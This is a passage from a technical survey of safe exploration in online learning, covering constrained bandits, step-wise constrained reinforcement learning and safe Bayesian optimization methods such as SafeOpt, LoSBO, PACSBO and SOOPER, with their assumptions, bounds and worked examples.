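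All these methods observe the constraint exactly after each round. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, shows that noise in this observation can make low positive-part violation impossible. Suppose the transmitter could be in either of two worlds. In the steady world, the limit is always 0.5 but the meter randomly reads 0.1 too high or too low. In the jumping world, the meter is exact but the limit jumps between 0.4 and 0.6. The readings look identical in both. Staying at 0.4 is always safe but loses 0.1 per round in the steady world, while playing 0.5 breaks the limit by 0.1 in half the rounds in the jumping world. Aggarwal proves that for any learner, either the regret in the steady world or the violation in the jumping world is at least 0.1 × T/3, or about 333 after 10,000 rounds.

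Knowing the noise distribution helps only a little. Even with Gaussian noise of known size, regret and positive-part violation can't both be of order T^a for any a below 1. Signed totals are easier to control because the noise averages out. Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, has expected regret of order √T and limits the largest total overspend in any stretch of consecutive rounds to order √(T log T). A battery recharged by later savings would need that much capacity to cover the overspending.

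### Zero violation when constraints change slowly

The transmitter had to stay silent because the next limit could be anything. If the limit can move by at most 0.01 per round and the last one was 0.5, a power of 0.49 is certain to be safe. Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, build on this idea to give the first guarantee of zero violation in every round with changing constraints of this kind. Let s be the most that g_t(x) can change between rounds at any point x. After each round, their simplest algorithm chooses the next point by minimizing the last loss subject to

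g_{t−1}(x) + s ≤ 0.

The new constraint's value at that point is at most g_{t−1}(x) + s, so the point satisfies the constraint. The guarantee holds with certainty because the learner observes each constraint exactly.

The assumptions replace what the learner can't know about the next round:

- the learner starts from a point that it knows to be safe;
- it knows s, the limit on how fast the constraint changes;
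- every round has some point with at least a fixed amount of slack, though the learner need not know which point;
- the losses and constraints are smooth, and the losses also change slowly in total.

The main result also requires *strongly convex* losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Hamoud and colleagues extend it to ordinary convex losses and give a primal-dual algorithm that needs less computation.

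Their regret compares the learner with the best safe point in each round separately, so one freak round no longer spoils the benchmark for the whole run. For strongly convex losses, it is of order

√((V_f + V_g)T),

where V_f is the total change in the losses and V_g = sT bounds the total change in the constraints. If the losses stay fixed, this is √s × T. With s = 0.01, the learner may lose on the order of 0.1 per round for as long as it runs. With s = 0.0001, the figure is 0.01. The average loss tends to zero only if s gets smaller as the run gets longer.

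If s is too small, the learner can violate the constraint. For example, if the designer sets s to 0.01 but the limit falls from 0.50 to 0.45 in one round, a transmitter at 0.49 would exceed the new limit by 0.04. A value that is too large keeps every round safe but makes the learner more cautious than necessary. If s is larger than the available slack, there may be no point that satisfies the tightened constraint.

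## Constraints at every step, and what knowing the dynamics buys

A learner with a budget per episode can use slack from its baseline to try an unfamiliar route on a few trips. A limit at every step rules this out, because taking an action whose expected cost is above the limit breaks the constraint, even if the learner takes it only once in a thousand trips.

The learner also has to check where each action leads, because an action within the limit can lead to a state where every available action exceeds it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to slow down or change direction well before it reaches a danger.

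### The safe subgraph

To find the actions that avoid such dead ends, one can work backwards from the end of an episode. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, start by counting every state as safe once the episode is over. Let τ now be the limit on expected cost at a single step. For each step h, from H back to 1:

- action a is safe in state s if c_h(s, a) ≤ τ and every state it can lead to is safe at step h + 1;
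- state s is safe at step h if it has at least one safe action.

The safe states and actions, with the transitions between them, form the *safe subgraph*. A policy that starts inside it and takes only safe actions never leaves it. Suppose the robot makes a trip of three steps with a limit of 0.05 per step:

| Step | State | Action | Expected cost | Can lead to | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | doorway | go through | 0.20 | end | no, over the limit |
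| 3 | hall | go through | 0.01 | end | yes |
| 2 | lobby | go forward | 0.02 | doorway (10%) or hall (90%) | no, because of the doorway |
| 2 | lobby | turn back | 0.08 | hall | no, over the limit |
| 2 | corridor | go forward | 0.03 | hall | yes |
| 1 | junction | turn left | 0.01 | lobby | no, because of the lobby |
| 1 | junction | turn right | 0.02 | corridor | yes |

Turning left has a lower cost than turning right, but it leads to the lobby, which has no safe action. Going left and then forward has an expected total cost of 0.059, compared with 0.060 for the safe route. Any per-episode budget that allows the safe route therefore also allows the lobby route.

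The safe subgraph depends on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A one-in-a-million chance of reaching the doorway would still make it unsafe to go forward from the lobby. As *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) points out, a limit on actions turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions. Some deterministic policy is then optimal, whereas a budget per episode may require a random mixture.

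### Knowing the full dynamics

Zheng and Ratliff (2020), in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the dynamics but not the rewards or costs. They give the example of a Mars rover that can predict its own movements but doesn't know how hazardous each place is. Their limit applies to a policy's long-run average cost, so individual steps may exceed it. The learner also starts with a safe baseline policy. In each round k, their algorithm, C-UCRL, does the following:

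1. It runs the baseline for h steps.
2. It adds a confidence radius to the average observed reward and cost of each state and action.
3. It finds the policy with the highest inflated reward among those whose inflated cost is within the limit.
4. It runs that policy for (k − 1)h steps.

Because the learner knows the dynamics, it can calculate exactly how often a policy will visit each state in the long run. Only the cost estimates can be wrong, so one confidence radius is enough, whereas OptPess-LP needs 1 + HS. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that C-UCRL finds in step 3 is safe, but Zheng and Ratliff do not prove that step 3 has a solution in the first round. They suggest running the baseline until its inflated cost is within the limit.

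C-UCRL's regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. After k rounds, its estimation errors are of order 1/√k. The new policy runs for about kh steps, so it loses reward of order √k in that round. Over K rounds, these losses add up to order K^(3/2), which is order T^(3/4) because T is about hK²/2. For a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 31,600. In episodic problems with unknown dynamics, OptPess-LP's regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes, which suggests that C-UCRL's slower rate comes from its fixed exploration schedule.

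The baseline also has to take every action in every state sometimes. A limit on average cost allows this, because low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones. With a limit at every step, such a baseline could be safe only if it never reached a state with an unsafe action.

### Knowing the dynamics that affect cost

Often only part of the dynamics matters for safety. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) describes a robot arm that overheats if it moves too often. The risk depends on the arm's recent activity, not on the location of its target. The learner knows an exact *abstract model* that leaves out such irrelevant details. The model can merge two states only if each action has the same cost in both and leads to each abstract state with the same probability. The constraint limits the expected cost per episode.

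Suppose half of the robot's parcels are urgent and its budget is 0.25. An urgent parcel earns a reward of 1 only if it goes by the crowded route, which has a cost of 1. Any other parcel earns 1 only if it goes by the quiet route, which has no cost. The abstract model leaves out urgency because it doesn't affect the cost of either route. A policy that ignores urgency earns 0.5 on average, however often it uses the crowded route. The best policy sends half of the urgent parcels by the crowded route and everything else by the quiet one, and earns 0.75.

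The expected cost of this better policy depends on the share of urgent parcels, which the robot has to learn. If it estimated the share at a quarter, it would send every urgent parcel by the crowded route, and its true expected cost would be 0.5, twice the budget. Simão and colleagues say that the abstract policy is safe but may be suboptimal, and that the detailed one can reach the optimum but has no safety guarantee.

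One version of AlwaysSafe therefore computes both policies before each episode. It plays the detailed policy if its cost would be within budget under all dynamics in the confidence set, and the abstract policy otherwise. Simão and colleagues prove that this leads to no violations with probability at least 1 − δ, but they give no regret bound. In their experiments, AlwaysSafe stayed within budget and eventually reached the best reward. However, they used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, so the algorithm they tested was less cautious than the one they proved safe.

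### Knowing which transitions are possible

A learner can obey a limit at every step without knowing the transition probabilities. In the simplest case, studied in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, the learner knows a safe action in every state. No state is then a dead end, so the paper's algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, can estimate the safe actions at each step separately.

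Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, allow dead ends but assume that the learner knows which states each action can lead to. They argue that no safe learner can have sublinear regret without this knowledge. A learner that wrongly believes an action can lead to an unsafe state may never try that action, even if it is the best one, and a learner that doesn't know an action can lead to an unsafe state may end up there.

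Observation can't fully replace such a list. If going forward from the lobby led to the doorway once in 10,000 tries, the robot would have about a 90% chance of never reaching it in 1,000 tries. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) uses similar prior knowledge. The designer supplies a coarse model that allows for everything the real environment can do, and uses it to work out when a violation becomes unavoidable.

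Shi and colleagues also make these assumptions:

- the learner knows a *seed* safe subgraph and its costs, so it has a safe policy for the first episode;
- the costs and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, and the learner knows the rewards;
- the learner can choose intermediate options between the seed's action and any other, like the intermediate powers of the radio transmitter;
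- options with similar features have similar rewards and similar consequences later in the episode.

The LSVI-NEW algorithm first explores inside the seed subgraph. Then, before each episode, it repeats the backward calculation using the highest plausible costs and the known lists of next states. With high probability, every action that passes is safe. The algorithm chooses among these actions by their optimistic rewards.

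Uncertainty about a later step can block an earlier action. The robot may know the exact cost of turning right, but it can't turn right until it knows that at least one action in the corridor is within the limit. Shi and colleagues therefore add reward bonuses for uncertainty about the costs of later steps as well as the current one.

The regret is at most of order H³√(d³K)/Δ_c, ignoring logarithmic factors. Δ_c is the limit minus both the seed's highest cost and an allowance for how much the cost of one action can vary with the state it leads to. If the limit is 0.5, the seed's highest cost is 0.2 and the allowance is 0.2, then Δ_c is 0.1. If the allowance were 0.3 or more, the theorem would give no useful bound.

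Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. As in the bandit lower bound, Δ_c appears in a separate term that does not grow with K, but here the term is of order H/Δ_c².

### Knowing only that a safe policy exists

If the learner knows only that some safe policy exists, it can't guarantee that its first episode is safe. Papers on this case therefore bound the positive-part violation, now summed over every step of every episode.

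SUCBVI, an algorithm by Xiong and colleagues, handles costs that depend only on the state. It starts by assuming that every state and action is safe. Before each episode, it runs the backward calculation with the lowest plausible costs and the next states it has seen so far. This rules out an action only when the data show that it is unsafe, so with high probability the algorithm never discards a safe one. SUCBVI then plans for reward using the remaining actions.

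Some violations happen because the learner still underestimates a cost. If a state's cost exceeds the limit by g, the learner needs on the order of 1/g² visits to identify the state as unsafe. Each visit adds g to the total violation, so the state contributes on the order of 1/g. Other violations happen when an action has an outcome the learner hasn't seen before, possibly a dead end, and the learner may then exceed the limit for the rest of the episode. There are at most S²AH combinations of state, action, step and next state, so these outcomes add at most S²AH² to the total. For 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 50,000, or half of the largest possible violation over 10,000 episodes.

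In experiments, SUCBVI's reward converged to the best achievable when the limit applies at every step. Three algorithms designed for a per-episode budget, including one by Liu and colleagues, converged to the best reward achievable under that weaker constraint.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) extends this approach to problems with too many states to list. Its algorithm, LSVI-AE, subtracts a penalty from an action's estimated reward if the action's lowest plausible cost exceeds the limit. The penalty grows as violations accumulate, so the learner tries risky actions mostly in early episodes. Regret and violation are both of order √K when the costs are linear in the features. Wei and colleagues assume that every state has a safe action, which rules out dead ends such as the lobby, but the learner need not know which action is safe.

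The algorithm SVAE, by Zuo and colleagues, needs only a safe policy from the starting state. It allows costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state. Like SUCBVI, it removes an action only once the data show that it is unsafe. With high probability, its violation is at most of order

H√(SAK) + S²AH²,

apart from logarithmic factors. If every action that is over the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the bound becomes

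SAH/Δ + S²AH²,

which grows only as a power of log K. In the example with 10 states, after a billion episodes, the general bound is about 2.3 million without constants or logarithms. With Δ = 0.1, it is 55,000.

Zuo and colleagues also calculate roughly how many trials it takes to rule out an unsafe action. If its own cost exceeds the limit by g, the number is 1/g². If it is unsafe only because it can lead to a dead end, the number is the total for all the actions in that state, divided by the probability of getting there. In the three-step example, these rules give:

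- 1/0.15², or about 44, for going through the doorway;
- 44/0.1, or about 440, for going forward from the lobby;
- 1/0.03², or about 1,110, for turning back in the lobby;
- the sum of the two lobby figures, about 1,560, for turning left at the junction.

If going forward from the lobby led to the doorway with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the figure for turning left would rise to about 45,600. The violation would not grow in the same way, because the robot would rarely meet the danger, but the robot could keep turning left for far longer. SVAE's regret bound therefore depends on how hard it is to rule out unsafe actions.

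### Why some violation is unavoidable

Xiong and colleagues prove that if a learner's expected regret is at most HK/24 in every problem, its expected violation is at least of order √(ST) in at least one problem, where T = HK is the total number of steps. Regret that grows more slowly than K eventually falls below HK/24.

The proof uses a set of problems that are like a building where a robot chooses a room in which to spend the last two-thirds of each episode. In the original version, one room is safe but earns nothing, and the others earn the full reward but slightly exceed the limit. In each alternative version, one of these rewarding rooms is safe. If the robot mostly stays in the room that earns nothing, it will have high regret in the alternative versions, and if it mostly uses the other rooms, it will break the limit in the original version.

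The excess in the unsafe rooms is small enough that the robot can't reliably tell the versions apart. With 5 actions and 9 steps, the building has 125 rooms. Over 10,000 episodes, the excess is about 0.023 per step and the expected violation is at least about 40. The excess in this construction shrinks as the run gets longer, so the result doesn't contradict the much smaller bounds for a fixed gap.

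It is also consistent with the zero-violation theorems, which assume more. But knowing the dynamics would not help here, because they are the same in all versions of the building. Neither would knowing which room is safe but unrewarding, because time spent there gives no information about the other rooms, as in the two-world argument for bandits. The proof would still work even if that room's cost were zero, because slack in one room can't offset an excess in another.

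LSVI-NEW avoids the lower bound because linear costs and intermediate options let it learn about new actions while taking safe ones. C-UCRL and OptPess-LP avoid it because their constraints apply to averages, so they can use slack in the constraints to explore. AlwaysSafe avoids it because it is given everything that affects cost in advance.

A limit at every step can also make the rewards harder to learn. Xiong and colleagues construct problems in which an unsafe option clearly earns the most. A learner that ignores the limit finds this option quickly, with regret of order T^(1/4). A learner that must keep its violation to order √T has to compare many safe options with similar rewards, and its regret is at least of order √(HST) in one of the problems.

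But the limit can also make learning easier by removing sources of randomness. In the three-step example, the only safe route has no random transitions. When total reward doesn't vary under any safe policy, SVAE's regret grows only as a power of log K.

### From prior knowledge to guarantee

The zero-violation guarantees in the table hold with high probability. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

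| What the learner knows or assumes | Algorithm | Limit applies to | Violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full dynamics; a safe baseline that tries every action | C-UCRL | long-run average cost | zero | T^(3/4) |
| an exact model of everything that affects cost | AlwaysSafe | expected cost per episode | zero | no bound |
| a safe action in every state; linear costs | SLUCB-QVI | each step | zero | √K |
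| possible next states; a seed safe subgraph with slack; linear costs and intermediate options | LSVI-NEW | each step | zero | √K |
| every state has a safe action, but the learner doesn't know which; linear costs | LSVI-AE | each step | √K | √K |
| a safe policy exists; costs depend only on the state | SUCBVI | each step | √K, or a power of log K with a fixed gap | √K |
| a safe policy exists | SVAE | each step | √K, or a power of log K with a fixed gap | √K, or less if rewards vary little |

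## Smoothness assumptions in continuous problems

A drug dose, a steering angle or a controller setting can take infinitely many values, so a learner can't try them all. To conclude that an untried value is safe, it has to assume that nearby values behave similarly. Without such an assumption, the two-world argument for bandits applies, because two cost functions can agree at every point tested so far and differ at the next one.

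Researchers usually require the unknown safety score f(x) of a setting x to be at least h. (A limit on cost takes this form if f is the budget minus the cost and h is zero.) Suppose the robot's steering has one setting between 0 and 1, the score must be at least 0.5, and the score at x = 0.3 is 0.9. If the score changes by at most 2 per unit of x, it is at least 0.9 − 2r at a distance r from 0.3, so every setting from 0.1 to 0.5 is safe. This limit on the slope, L = 2, is a *Lipschitz constant*. If the true slope could be as steep as 4, the score at 0.5 might be only 0.1.

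### Gaussian processes and the norm of a function

*Gaussian-process regression* combines many noisy measurements into an estimate of the whole function. It relies on a *kernel*, k(x, x′), which describes how closely the values at two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)).

This equals 1 when the points coincide and approaches 0 when they are several *length scales* ℓ apart. At each point, the regression gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and grows away from them. The learner uses the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x), and a larger β makes it more cautious.

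For a normal distribution, β = 2 would give about 95% coverage at one point. But the regression treats f as a random draw, whereas a safety guarantee must hold for one fixed function, at every point and throughout the run. To find a β that works for a fixed function, the proofs need a limit on its complexity, measured by the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm*, ‖f‖. A smaller norm means the function is smoother or fits the kernel better, as *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026) explains.

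The functions in this space are sums of copies of the kernel, or limits of such sums. If f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + a_m k(x, x_m), then

‖f‖² = sum over i and j of a_i a_j k(x_i, x_j).

A single bump of height 3 therefore has norm 3. For the kernel above, the norm limits how large f can be, since |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖, and how fast it can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖√(2(1 − k(x, x′))).

When two points are a little under half a length scale apart, k = 0.9 and a function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.45 between them. A function that falls from 1 to −1 between them must have a norm of at least 4.5. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) and *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) both use this kind of continuity in their algorithms and assume the learner knows the norm or an upper bound on it.

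Let B be an upper bound on the norm and R a limit on the spread of the noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the multiplier that most safety proofs use:

β_t = B + R√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most information about f that the measurements could provide. With this β, the intervals contain f at every point and in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

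A noiseless example shows how B controls the reach of a measurement. Suppose the score must be at least 0 and the learner has measured a score of 1 at one point. With β = B, the lower end of the interval at another point is k − B√(1 − k²), where k is the kernel value for the two points. It stays above 0 out to a distance of

ℓ√(ln(1 + 1/B²)).

The distance is 0.47 length scales for a bound of B = 2, 0.10 for B = 10 and 0.05 for B = 20. When B is large, doubling it halves the distance.

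### SafeOpt

*Bayesian optimization* uses a model of this kind to look for the best setting when each trial is expensive. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds the requirement that every trial be safe. It starts from one or more points known to be safe, and in each round it does the following:

1. It computes a lower and an upper confidence bound on f at every point, keeping the tightest bounds found so far.
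2. It adds a new point x′ to the safe set if some safe point x has a lower bound of at least h + L|x − x′|.
3. Within the safe set, it finds the points that might still be the best, and the points where a good result could make further points safe.
4. Among all of these, it tries the point with the widest interval.

In the steering example, the safe set first reaches 0.5. If trials there give a lower bound of 0.8, the safe set grows to 0.65, because (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 0.15.

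If the assumptions hold, with probability at least 1 − δ SafeOpt never tries an unsafe point and converges to the best point it can reach safely. It may never reach a better region that lies beyond an unsafe one. A variant popular in robotics drops the Lipschitz constant and checks the lower bound at the new point directly, as in the noiseless example. Researchers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune controllers and deep brain stimulation.

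### Can engineers bound the norm?

The proof of safety needs a number for B, the bound on the function's norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can derive one from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways. One treats it as a kind of energy that penalizes rapid oscillation, and another builds it up from the function's values at finitely many points. These help with intuition, but the first does not turn an engineer's knowledge of a machine into a number, and the second gives only lower bounds. A preliminary tuning phase can't supply B either, because its trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure SafeOpt's safety in practice while the algorithm depends on such a bound.

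Fiedler and colleagues found no implementation that used the multiplier from the proofs. Programmers had set β to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions of norm 10, with 10,000 data sets for each function. On average, the intervals missed part of the function for 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failures were concentrated in some functions. The test is somewhat harsh, because the data came from the range 0 to 1 but the intervals had to hold from −2 to 2.

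They then ran SafeOpt itself, again on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 trials per run. For the versions with a norm bound, they set δ to 0.01 and used a form of the proven multiplier that is easier to compute.

| SafeOpt's setting | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
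| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, too small | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, correct | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, too large | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is where the chosen setting's score falls between the threshold and the maximum. With B = 2.5, the average failure rate across functions is below the guaranteed 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, and for the worst one, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe trial.

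The formula for β shows why a large norm bound B stops exploration. With the noise level in these experiments, β after one trial is about 10.4 when B = 10, so nearly all of it comes from B. The lower bound at the tested point is then about 1.0 below the measured score, or about 2.0 below it when B = 20. If the starting point has less slack than this margin, the safe set can't grow. Repeating the trial 20 times would reduce the two margins to about 0.23 and 0.46, but the run would be over by then.

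A correct norm bound also isn't enough if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, SafeOpt again tried unsafe points. The paper's figures for how often this happened are inconsistent, since it reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 9.43% of runs on the worst function.

### Relying only on slope and noise limits

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the norm out of the safety test altogether. In their algorithm, LoSBO, the Gaussian process only suggests where to look. After measuring y at a point x, LoSBO adds a new point x′ to the safe set if

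y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|x − x′| on the way to x′. If L and E are valid and the starting point is safe, every trial is safe with certainty, whatever kernel or β the designer chooses. In the steering example with E = 0.1, a measured score of 0.9 at 0.3 makes the settings from 0.15 to 0.45 safe.

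In the same experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. It used β = 2, which is harmless here because β affects only exploration. There is no proof that LoSBO finds the best reachable point, and its designers suspect it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases.

The difficulty is now in finding L, the bound on the slope, and E, the bound on the error. The experiments set L to the true function's steepest slope on a fine grid plus 10%, but nobody tuning a real machine knows the true function. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding such a bound is "not trivial" in practice, although engineers have used a method of this type to tune a car's lateral controller. A strict limit on the error also rules out Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. The case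 for LoSBO is that engineers can discuss a maximum slope. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, and say that users must judge the assumption case by case.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too, and estimate the norm instead. The norm of the regression estimate μ tends to approach the true norm from below, and an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate. PACSBO therefore trains a neural network to predict the true norm from the norm of μ and a measure of how densely the learner has sampled. The training data come from SafeOpt runs on artificial functions whose norms are known.

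PACSBO then checks the prediction by generating q random functions that fit the measurements and requiring B to be at least their average norm plus a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. If the prediction keeps failing the check, PACSBO multiplies it by a user-chosen safety factor. In a toy problem with a true norm of 1, the check required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

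A value of B that passes is valid with probability at least 1 − δ if the random functions have, on average, a norm at least as large as the true one. Whether they do depends partly on the range the designer chooses for the random functions' coefficients, so the designer must guess that range instead of the norm. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails for some constructed functions. No finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow dip between two measured points. The theorem also covers only a single estimate, and they leave proving the safety of the whole algorithm to later work.

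The experiments are small but encouraging. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried unsafe points on a function of norm 2. PACSBO stayed safe even though its random functions were also too smooth, so its safety came from the neural network rather than the theorem. PACSBO also tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum on a rotating arm, with no failures in 15 samples. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) continues the work on norm estimation.

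### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

The third reply is to drop the requirement of zero violation. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) let the designer choose a fraction α of trials that may be unsafe. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, assumes nothing about the smoothness of f. It sets β from a caution level that rises after each unsafe trial and falls after each safe one. When the level is 1 or more, β is infinite and the algorithm uses only the points known to be safe at the start. When the level is 0 or less, β is zero and the algorithm treats its estimate as exact.

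Suppose there are 50 trials and α = 0.3, so that at most 15 may be unsafe. With the update rate from the paper's experiments and a starting level of 0, an unsafe trial raises the level by 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by 0.55. If the first trial is unsafe, the level rises to 1.45 and the algorithm has to use a known safe point next. If the first trial is safe and the second is unsafe, the level reaches only 0.90, so the algorithm becomes more cautious but can still try new points. If the learner observes f exactly, the limit of 15 holds with certainty.

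Noise makes it harder to count violations. The version for noisy readings counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is above the threshold by a margin. Setting that margin requires a known limit on how often large errors occur, or a sample of the noise from which to estimate that limit. The fraction of unsafe trials is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ.

In simulations with 20 trials and α = 0.1, SAFE-BOCP kept its violation rate below the target whether or not the kernel was correct. SafeOpt had no violations when both the kernel and the norm bound were valid, but it exceeded the target when the bound was too small or the length scale was three times too long. When all the assumptions were correct, SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% of the best value and SafeOpt reached about 83%.

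Limiting the number of violations does not limit their size, so α = 0.1 allows two crashes in 20 trials. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of the applications that Zhang and colleagues test, but not for tuning a machine that one bad trial could destroy. The table lists what each method needs to be safe.

| Method | What its safety rests on | Promise if that holds |
|---|---|---|
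| SafeOpt | safe starting point; correct kernel; norm bound; Lipschitz constant; limit on the spread of the noise | no unsafe trial, with probability at least 1 − δ |
| LoSBO | safe starting point; Lipschitz constant; largest possible error | no unsafe trial, with certainty |
| PACSBO | safe starting point; correct kernel; random functions with large enough norms | each norm estimate is valid with probability at least 1 − δ; no proof for a whole run |
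| SAFE-BOCP | safe starting point; exact readings, or a limit on large errors | at most a fraction α of unsafe trials, with certainty or with probability at least 1 − δ |

### Control with unknown continuous dynamics

All four methods choose one setting per trial, but a racing car's controller chooses a new action many times a second, and each action changes the car's position and speed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of a safe baseline policy from finite problems to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm, SOOPER, learns a model of how the next state depends on the current state and action. The baseline, called a *prior policy*, might come from a simulator or from old data.

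The constraint limits the expected total cost of an episode, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. Before each action a in state s, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + γ^t × Q(s, a) < τ,

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the inequality holds, SOOPER takes the action that the new policy proposes. Otherwise, it switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode.

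Suppose the robot's prior policy heads for the service corridor, the budget is 1 and there is no discounting. Halfway through a trip via the lobby, the robot has had no near-collisions. If taking one more step and then heading for the corridor would cost at most 0.7, it takes the step. If the upper bound for the step after that is 1.1, it heads for the corridor immediately. OptPess-LP couldn't do this because it had no estimate of the baseline's cost from places the baseline never visits. SOOPER calculates this estimate from its model, and the smoothness assumption lets it use data from one place to make predictions about another.

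SOOPER makes Q pessimistic by adding a multiple λ of the model's uncertainty to the cost at every step. The proof can require a very large λ. It is 5,940 for γ = 0.99, four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to an episode's estimated cost, even though its true cost can't exceed 100.

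SOOPER trains the new policy inside the model, where unsafe actions do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the rule would switch to the prior policy, and the new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would still earn. The new policy learns to avoid the switch whenever it can earn more by continuing. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages exploration. The training problem has no explicit constraint, so standard reinforcement learning methods can solve it.

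### What the SOOPER theorem assumes

The theorem requires the following:

- the noise in the dynamics is Gaussian, independent from step to step and of constant size;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs have known Lipschitz constants;
- each component of the dynamics has an RKHS norm below a known bound;
- the model is *calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its confidence set contains the true dynamics in every episode;
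- the prior policy is safe under all the dynamics that are plausible at the start, and from every state it costs no more than the best safe policy.

The main proof also treats the rewards and costs as known, though the paper outlines an extension to unknown ones. Under these assumptions, the theorem states that every episode's expected cost is within budget with probability at least 1 − δ, and that regret over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ is the information gain. This regret bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). The assumption about the prior policy's cost matters mainly for regret, because SOOPER may end up with a worse policy if the prior policy costs more than the best safe policy from some states.

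However, the switching rule can exceed the budget on average, even when the learner knows the dynamics exactly. Suppose the budget is 1, the prior policy has zero cost, and a manoeuvre has a 50% chance of causing an accident with a cost of 1.8. One manoeuvre has an expected cost of 0.9, so the rule allows it. If there is no accident, the accumulated cost is still zero and the rule allows a second attempt. Since the second attempt happens half of the time, the total expected cost is 0.9 + 0.45 = 1.35. The proof averages over all outcomes of the step before the switch, but the learner switches only after the bad outcomes and takes further risks after the good ones. Counting 0.9 against the budget for each attempt, whether or not an accident followed, would prevent the second attempt and keep this example within budget.

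### Experiments with neural networks

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the prior policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. They used five random seeds and usually estimated each policy's cost from 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or beat the final reward of every other method that also stayed within the limit. The comparison included SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and two standard CMDP methods with no safety guarantee during learning.

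SOOPER also met the constraint and improved on the prior policy in two further simulations. In one, the learner had to swing up a pole on a cart while seeing only three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. In the other, the prior policy came from a fixed set of 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled racing car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Delays in the motors and motion tracking made the task harder. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. Averaged over five seeds, the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward by the end and met the safety constraint throughout learning. Five runs are too few to confirm a small failure probability. Even if none had failed, a true failure rate of 45% would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence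 level.

In all these experiments, the model was a group of neural networks, and SOOPER measured uncertainty by how much their predictions disagreed. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice and note that designers can recalibrate such models after training. But the networks have no known norm bound from which to calculate β or λ, and nobody has verified that their confidence sets contain the true dynamics. Networks that learn from the same data can make the same wrong prediction, in which case the measured uncertainty would be low and the rule would switch too late. SafeOpt's users faced a similar gap between proof and practice when they replaced the proven multiplier with β = 2.

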